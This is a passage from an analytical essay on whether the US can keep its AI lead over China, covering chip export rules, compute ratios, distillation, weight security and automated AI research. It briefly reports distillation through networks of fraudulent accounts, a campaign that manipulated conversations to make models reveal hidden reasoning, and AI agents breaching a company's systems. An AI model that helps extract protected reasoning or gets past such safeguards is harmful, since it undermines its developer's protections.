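A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to end this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres, which is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Data centres that already provide this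 much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot now improves at about the same pace as the frontier. If it released a model only once a year and each release still brought the same improvement, it would improve at half that pace. Its lag would then grow by six months every year, and a five-month lag would reach one year in about 14 months.

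That is a pessimistic case for Moonshot. Longer intervals could bring bigger improvements, and the company may keep some of its foreign compute through licences or evasion. Other Chinese developers may also have more chips at home, but they face obstacles besides the rule. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the sources blamed part of the delay on better American defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

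### Does scarcity make China stronger?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, mainly for its timeline. Anthropic says that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 and that the next two years will therefore decide the contest. Ding pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in a January 2025 essay, and that people in the field had been calling artificial general intelligence "two years away" since at least 2017.

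Ding also argued from history that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead in 2028 is less valuable, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls matter more. The controls might push China to develop its own advanced chips sooner and other suppliers to build supply chains that Washington cannot control. Ding added that tighter controls would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety.

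This criticism casts doubt on how much a longer lead by 2028 would matter, not on whether controls would produce one. How much it would matter depends on how fast AI changes the world. Ding accepted that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but thought organisations would still need time to adapt.

Some evidence suggests that the controls help Chinese chipmakers find customers. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as sales of Nvidia's H200 stalled and Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. In response to this objection, Anthropic noted in its paper that China had launched its big state programmes for chipmaking years before the controls began. Huawei is also held back for now mainly by a shortage of memory rather than buyers, so extra demand alone will not raise its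 output much.

This could change in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced manufacturing, though its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If these forecasts are right, Ding's warning about Chinese self-sufficiency and Anthropic's forecast for 2028 could both be correct, because the controls would bring their benefits first and most of their drawbacks later.

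A shortage of chips may also force developers to use them more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that American restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs and open collaboration, citing DeepSeek's R1, whose post-training cost less than $300,000. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training the base model. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* also points out that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the ban. A newer example is GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in November 2026. The company says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), match models three or four times its size.

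Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers are innovating, but argues that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute rather than replace it. It adds that finding those algorithms takes many experiments, which also need compute. Chinese companies have published many of their methods and model weights, and American companies can apply the same ideas to far more chips. Efficiency therefore closes the gap only if Chinese companies improve faster than American companies can copy them. Executives at Chinese developers have named compute as a chief constraint and worried that they will fall further behind, which is the best evidence that scarcity hurts them more than it helps.

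### Could compute separate one American company from the others?

Compute is a much weaker source of advantage inside the United States. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, that difference amounts to a lead of about one month, or less than three months if software does not improve at all. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June 2026. A company would need 50 times as much compute as its nearest rival to be a year ahead on compute alone, or 15 times as much if software improves only threefold a year.

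Google comes closest to having the computing power for a lasting lead. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. About half goes to its cloud business, and its search, advertising and other services use part of the rest. If Google had given everything to its AI laboratory, it would have had almost three times as much compute as OpenAI, which is worth a lead of about three months. It would also have taken chips away from Anthropic, which rents many of them from Google, but it would have had to give up a large and growing business.

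Renting makes it hard for one company to deprive the others of computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Even direct competitors rent to one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with a popular model that falls behind in computing power can therefore catch up quickly by renting more, as long as someone has chips to spare.

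There may be fewer spare AI chips in a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. A company that had signed long contracts early, or had much higher revenue, could then leave its rivals short of compute. But two companies growing at the same pace would still be close to each other, so the concentration would hurt smaller developers most.

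It would also slow both of them down, since their compute could then grow no faster than the world's supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch calculates that this spending would have to more than double every year for compute to keep quadrupling. When compute grows more slowly, the same compute ratio amounts to a longer lead. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and software improved threefold, China's sevenfold deficit would put it 12 months behind instead of nine, although the capability gap would be no larger. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic would still amount to only about two months.

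## How do followers catch up, and can a leader stop them?

Chinese developers do better than one would expect from their chips alone, and American companies rarely stay ahead of one another for long, partly because followers learn from the leader. They read published research, hire the leader's staff, train their models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation) and sometimes steal its secrets. If American companies blocked distillation completely, their lead over China would probably grow by three to seven months. Leads between American companies would change much less, because ideas and staff move easily between them.

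### Ideas, staff and open weights

Every developer can read a published method on the day it appears, but publication doesn't supply the chips and data needed to use it, and often leaves out practical details that matter at scale. The leader can read the followers' papers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how developers with little compute compete, judges each route by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, because otherwise the gap doesn't narrow. If a new method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Many Chinese developers are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

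A follower can gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the broad features of its design, yet came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's program scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the full details the same day the academics published their paper.

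Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, yet DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. Epoch roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute. Epoch also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were longer.

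But a follower that knows a method works still has to run experiments to find out how, then train a new model. This might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not replaced their own research.

Researchers who change employers can tell their new colleagues what the papers leave out, including which experiments failed. They can't bring the old employer's chips, and they move to leaders as well as followers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but many others have left universities for the richest developers. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so movement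 between the two countries may well help the leader more than the follower. Movement between American companies mostly helps whoever is behind. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in California, where the law voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Open-weight models give followers the most at once, because anyone with enough hardware can run them or train them further. They do not include the training data or the means of making the next model. Since the American frontier models are closed, open weights mainly spread what the best followers have achieved. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, for example, a new developer could start from a model about five months behind the frontier.

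China's position is hard to undermine by hindering one company because the country has dozens of strong developers and, as Gul points out, no single point of failure. The food-delivery company Meituan entered the field only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The supply of open weights could still shrink, because developers often change their minds about openness. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

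### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. The developer usually discards the poor answers first. Training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to produce answers like the ones that remain.

In the original form of the technique, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text at each point in an answer. A developer can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones. Outsiders who pay to use a closed model normally see only the answers, which carry less information than the probabilities.

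Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). One project dates from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the preview version of o1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

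Later projects extended the method to other skills. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to do the same. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times.

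The amounts of data can be small. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The scores in Epoch AI's essay show how much of the teacher's ability survived:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
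| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student models kept most of the teacher model's ability, but the smallest lost more than half. A follower therefore cannot use distillation to avoid training large models. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other work. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require broad knowledge.

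Imitating a teacher also does not replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers normally need a great deal of this to make a model reason well in many settings. The teacher can help by providing the scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. The student's developer must still run the practice on its own chips.

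### How many months is distillation worth?

Epoch AI compared distilled and ordinary models that reached the same scores. The distilled models had needed several times less compute in their first stage of training on graduate-level science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics benchmark. This gap suggests that narrow benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold.

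The formula that converts compute ratios into months also applies to the compute saved by distillation. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three to five times as far, it brings the follower three to five months closer to the leader when effective compute grows 50-fold a year. With 15-fold annual growth, it brings the follower five to seven months closer.

Tarun Chhabra estimates that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, which implies that distillation shortened it by more, roughly six to nine months. For that to be right, distillation would have to make Chinese compute four to eight times as effective at the slower rate of progress, or seven to 19 times at the faster one. The low end is consistent with Epoch's guess, but the high end is well above it.

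### Is distillation the main reason the gap narrowed?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

The strongest official accusation came in September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The three American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

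AI companies report that competitors distil their models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. If a typical exchange contains 10,000 tokens, as Epoch assumes, MiniMax alone collected over 100 billion tokens, many times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

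But the volume of copying does not show how much of a model's ability came from it. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, though it may have used other American models more heavily. The timing also casts doubt on some of the agencies' claims. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. They also say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. That left time to improve the last stages of training but not to shape the whole model.

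Distillation probably explains a substantial part of China's position, and perhaps as much as half of the catching up that Chinese developers have done by learning from others. The evidence does not support calling it the core of everything they do. Distillation alone also cannot take a follower past the leader. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

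### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether AI that can improve AI would automatically secure the leader's position, because a follower might use the leader's own model to get ahead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, then sells access to GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to help build its own GPT-9, and would then have the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

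A follower can use the leader's model as a researcher and programmer, which is different from training on its answers. MiniMax has already done this on a modest scale. According to the three agencies, it used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write, analyse and refine software for its own development work.

The argument depends on how much compute the follower has. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before any customer did, and could start on GPT-9 first. To overtake it, a rival would need to get from GPT-8 to a GPT-9-level model faster than OpenAI, with enough chips for both the experiments and the final training run. A company with similar compute, such as Anthropic or Google, might manage it. A company with a tenth as much would save a lot of money and time but would probably still finish after OpenAI.

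OpenAI could also refuse to sell the help. Its terms already forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. These rules are hard to enforce because much of the work of building an AI model looks like ordinary programming. A leader could instead sell a weaker general model, offer only specialised products, or limit how much work each customer can buy, but any of these would reduce its sales.

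### Blocking access to the model

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese developers get around this through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

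To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on one valuable skill, and it shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. These measures had not stopped distillation by September, when Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times the number it had reported in February (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Distillers also want the best models available. The only case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation.

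OpenAI has concentrated on hiding the reasoning that its reasoning models write out before they answer, and does not show customers the full text. This text is valuable because it shows how to solve a problem, while the answer may contain only the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July 2026, whose operators manipulated conversations to get models to reproduce the hidden reasoning. They did not break into any computer system.

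OpenAI's latest defences appear to work against the attacks it has tested. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. But attackers may find methods that OpenAI has not tried, and they can still train on ordinary answers, as the Shanghai researchers did.

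Defenses against distillation also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objected that customers are billed for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, since the first sign of trouble often appears there. The American agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. If a company suspected the wrong customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

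A leader has limited legal means of stopping distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover it, even when companies did it on a large scale without permission. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

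Even so, stronger safeguards have begun to slow some followers. They reportedly caused part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. But according to The Business Times, Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards probably delayed it by no more than a month or two. The evidence that they contributed to the delay is also weak, since it comes from a single unnamed source.

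Another unnamed source said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. So OpenAI and Anthropic may protect their own models without doing much to preserve the American lead. If a Google model is only slightly weaker than theirs, a Chinese developer loses little by switching to it. Preventing this would require every American company near the frontier to defend its models about equally well, including those that would rather spend the effort on winning customers.

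### Protecting weights and secrets

A follower that stole the leader's weights would have the leader's model immediately. The stolen model would also be ideal for training other models, because the thief could read the full probabilities behind every answer. The leader's lead in calendar time at that level of ability would shrink to the time the theft took. But the thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, and would not automatically learn how the leader had trained it. The lead would grow again unless the thief kept stealing new models or learned to improve the old one as fast as its developer did.

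*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, defines five levels of security by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level one stops amateurs, and level two stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four stops most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level five stops most of those states' top-priority operations. RAND expected that protection against the most capable attackers would take years of further investment. It would also slow research, because it limits how many people and machines can use the weights.

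Two incidents in October 2026 show that the leading companies remain vulnerable. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported a claim by researchers at the security start-up Cathedral that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no weights or source code had been exposed.

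Neither incident involved the loss of a model, but meetings and messages are where a spy would find algorithms. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters take up about three terabytes. A company can watch for transfers of that size, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences. A leader could therefore guard its weights and still lose many of the methods behind them.

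If a leader publishes less, followers lose the easiest way to learn its methods. One drawback is that recruiting becomes harder, because many researchers want public credit for their work, as Bostrom noted in his 2017 paper on openness. The benefit may also be short-lived. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but other companies had reasoning models within months.

### Keeping the best model internal

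A company can prevent distillation of its best model by not selling access to it. Outsiders then cannot train on the model's answers or use it to do research. In the short run, the company also has more chips for research, because it does not need them to serve customers.

A leader that gives up its customers loses the revenue that pays for its next chips. Anthropic's planned spending on compute in early 2026 was about four-fifths of its revenue at the time. A company in that position could not go without customers for long unless investors or a government replaced the money.

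A leader could instead sell an older model and keep the newest for its own staff. If every American company waited six months before releasing a model, distillers would be working from models at least six months old. But first place among the American companies has often changed hands within three months, so a company that waited alone would soon be selling a worse product than its competitors. A company would lose little by waiting only if it were already far ahead, or if its rivals also agreed to wait or had to.

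### If the defences worked

If American companies prevented all distillation and theft but kept selling their models, Chinese developers could still use published research, their own discoveries, one another's open-weight models and whatever they learned from seeing what the American models can do. Adding the estimated time saved by distillation to the usual six-to-nine-month lag gives an American lead of about nine to 16 months. A two-year lead would require a much larger advantage in compute, or secrecy that also kept new methods from spreading.

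A company finds it harder to keep its methods secret if it wants any benefit from its results. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside the company could use or distil, but every rival learned from them that such a model was possible. A competing American company with similar compute could then look for the method itself, or hire someone who knew it. To get a year ahead of such a company, the leader would have to keep the people who understood its advance and make new advances faster than its rivals could work them out.

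## Would AI that does AI research widen the lead?

Automating AI research would almost certainly widen the capability gap, because the leader would speed up before the follower did. The lead in time would stay the same if the follower sped up just as much once it reached the same level, but would grow if the follower had too few chips to do so. Some of this speed-up has already begun. An outside assessment found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. So far this has not separated the top American companies from one another.

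### How the feedback loop works

AI software improves when researchers think of new methods, test them and build the successful ones into the next model. If an AI system could do all of this work, each new model would be better at research and would help produce a still better model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined what would happen if this loop ran on a fixed stock of chips.

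The AI workforce could be very large. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that there could be hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the whole job of AI research might be slow. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. More efficient software would then reduce the thinking time needed.

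Diminishing returns slow the loop, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson used a toy model to show how the loop and diminishing returns interact. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If each later doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

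Now suppose that each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in six weeks, and four researchers finish the third in just under five weeks. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the toy model, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually slow the process, but nobody knows how far those limits lie above the abilities of the first fully automated researchers.

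### When progress speeds up

Outside the toy model, the result depends on what Eth and Davidson call r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. A more capable model counts as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the old model would.

One doubling of software therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The research needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor, while the number of AI researchers doubles. This gives:

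time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is greater than 1 (a software intelligence explosion) and more time if r is less than 1. The table uses Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
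| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 doublings in 7 months, and 8 more months for the fourth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 doublings in about 10 months |
| 1 | Equal | 12 doublings in a year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | Doublings shrink towards zero within 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | Doublings shrink towards zero within 2.7 months |

Analysts estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI did this for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

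Eth and Davidson raised these figures because they leave out post-training and new capabilities, each of which might increase r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, and under that condition gave a software intelligence explosion a 30% to 60% probability if nobody intervened to prevent it. The adjustments are rough, and the final range includes values both above and below 1. An explosion is therefore a serious possibility under the model, but the data behind it cannot show whether one would happen.

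Even if r were below 1, a leader could speed up several-fold for a year before progress fizzled. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took only three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 pace, the second about a year and a half, and the third about one year.

### Experiments need chips

All these estimates of r come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so much of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Some methods may also help only at larger scale, as the comparison between the transformer and the older LSTM suggests. Each increase in computing power may have made new improvements easy to find, and researchers would run out of these if the number of chips stopped growing.

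Eth and Davidson replied that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Developers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments become less informative as the gap in scale between them and frontier models grows, and Eth and Davidson accepted that a shortage of chips could substantially lower r.

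Choosing experiments well makes up for some of the missing compute. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much by giving 20 AI models eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that baseline (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

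This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then, so the newest models reach a good result much sooner. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, no faster than before.

Deciding which projects are worth doing is a different skill, and models may be worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The pairs cover only safety research, but all AI research requires choosing a direction before designing the experiments.

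Training time could also slow the loop, since a large model can take months to train. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75% as long. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the whole transition up to three times as long. A delay of that size would give a follower more time to automate its own research before the leader had finished.

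### A wider gap with the same calendar lead

Suppose two developers are six months apart and each gains 14 points a year on the ECI, the pace Epoch AI measured for the frontier after September 2024. The leader is then 7 points ahead. Suppose also that once a developer's models score 180, a threshold chosen only for illustration, they can speed up its progress fourfold, to 56 points a year.

| Months after the leader reaches 180 | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
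|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 173 | 7 | 6 months |
| 3 | 194 | 176.5 | 17.5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 208 | 180 | 28 | 6 months |
| 12 | 236 | 208 | 28 | 6 months |

When the follower reaches 180, the leader is 28 points ahead, or two years of progress at the old pace. But the follower then speeds up fourfold too and needs only six months to gain 28 points, so the calendar lead stays at six months. If the follower did not speed up, it would need two years to reach the leader's score of 208, and by month 12 the lead would have grown to three and a half years.

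This also holds if the speed-up is gradual. As long as each developer's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later, however fast that progress becomes.

Even if the lead didn't grow, it could be decisive in a software intelligence explosion. If r were 1.4 and the first doubling took one month, the leader would reach the physical limits within 5.6 months of full automation. A follower six months behind would not yet have reached full automation, as in Bostrom's case of a very short transition.

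A fourfold speed-up is a large assumption. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's estimates of how much its pace of progress had increased by the model's launch in April 2026. The increase was 1.86-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with the later Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on a jump over only two months, so it is weak evidence of what a company could sustain for a year. With a twofold speed-up, the gap in the example would grow to 14 points instead of 28, and the calendar lead would again stay at six months.

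### What would lengthen the calendar lead

The follower's pace would also depend on its chips. In the toy model, a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips can run only a seventh as many AI researchers. Its first doubling would take 14 months instead of two, and the explosion that took the leader eight months would take the follower 56.

The earlier estimates, which put China a fixed number of months behind, assumed that effective compute grew equally fast on both sides. If AI systems did most of the research and each company kept its results to itself, the developer with more chips would also improve its software faster, and its lead in months would keep growing.

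The toy model exaggerates the difference, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so seven times as many do not make seven times as much progress. Suppose instead that the follower's pace doubles when it reaches 180, while the leader's has quadrupled. The follower then needs a year to cover the 28 points. A year later the gap is 56 points and the calendar lead is two years. This is one of the few ways a lead of several months could grow to several years without the follower slowing down.

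Better research judgement could add to the leader's advantage in chips. If experimental efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a follower whose models are six months behind gets a quarter as much out of each chip used for experiments. If the follower also had a seventh as many chips, the leader would have 28 times as much effective compute for experiments. At the pace before December 2025, a six-month lead would make the leader only about a third more efficient, and it would have about nine times as much effective compute.

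Access to the leader's models matters even more than these differences in judgement. In the worked example, suppose the leader sells its new research system on the day it reaches 180, and the follower has enough chips to use it fully. Both then improve four times as fast, so the gap stays at 7 points, but the follower can cover that distance in six weeks. If the leader waits three months before selling, the calendar lead is just under four months. The lead remains at six months only if the leader withholds the system until the follower has built its own. Whitfill's argument that a follower could use the leader's model to get ahead is therefore strongest when the model is a capable researcher, but that is also when the leader has the most reason to keep it private.

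Participants at a 2025 workshop confirmed that companies already use new models for research before releasing them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), who describe the workshop in *When AI Builds AI*, expect a company to hold back its best model for longer as automated research becomes more important to its competitive position. A follower might then not know that it had fallen behind.

Automation could also reduce the number of employees who understand the latest advances well enough to take them to a competitor, if AI systems design the experiments and write few explanations that people can follow. But a successful theft would do more damage. A thief who copied the weights of an automated researcher would gain the results of past research and a system that could make new discoveries, and could run as many copies of it as the thief's chips allowed.

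### What would shorten it

A limit on what software can achieve would help the follower. Suppose the leader gains 28 points at the faster pace, then stops improving at 208 in month 6. The follower catches up in month 12. If the leader instead returns to its old pace of 14 points a year, the follower never fully catches up, but the capability gap shrinks back to 7 points and the calendar lead settles at six months again. The limit therefore removes most of the extra gap in either case, but it ends the lead only if other sources of progress, such as new chips, also run out or the follower gains ground in them.

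Copying shortens the lead if followers can learn new methods faster than the leader's AI systems discover them. People might need three months to copy an idea. In that time, a leader moving four times as fast as before would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The follower would need to automate its own research to keep up, even if it knew what to copy.

If several developers automated their research at almost the same time, none would gain much of a lead over the others. Two companies one month apart would be less than 5 points apart after a fourfold speed-up. The leading American companies are in roughly this position. They have similar chips and models, so each could expect the others to speed up soon after it did. The lead over Chinese developers could grow more, since they are further behind and have much less compute.

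Progress also sped up at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, but the leader's advantage in months did not grow, because followers soon copied the new method. A speed-up that depended on running millions of AI researchers would be harder for a developer with few chips to copy.

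### How far automation has come

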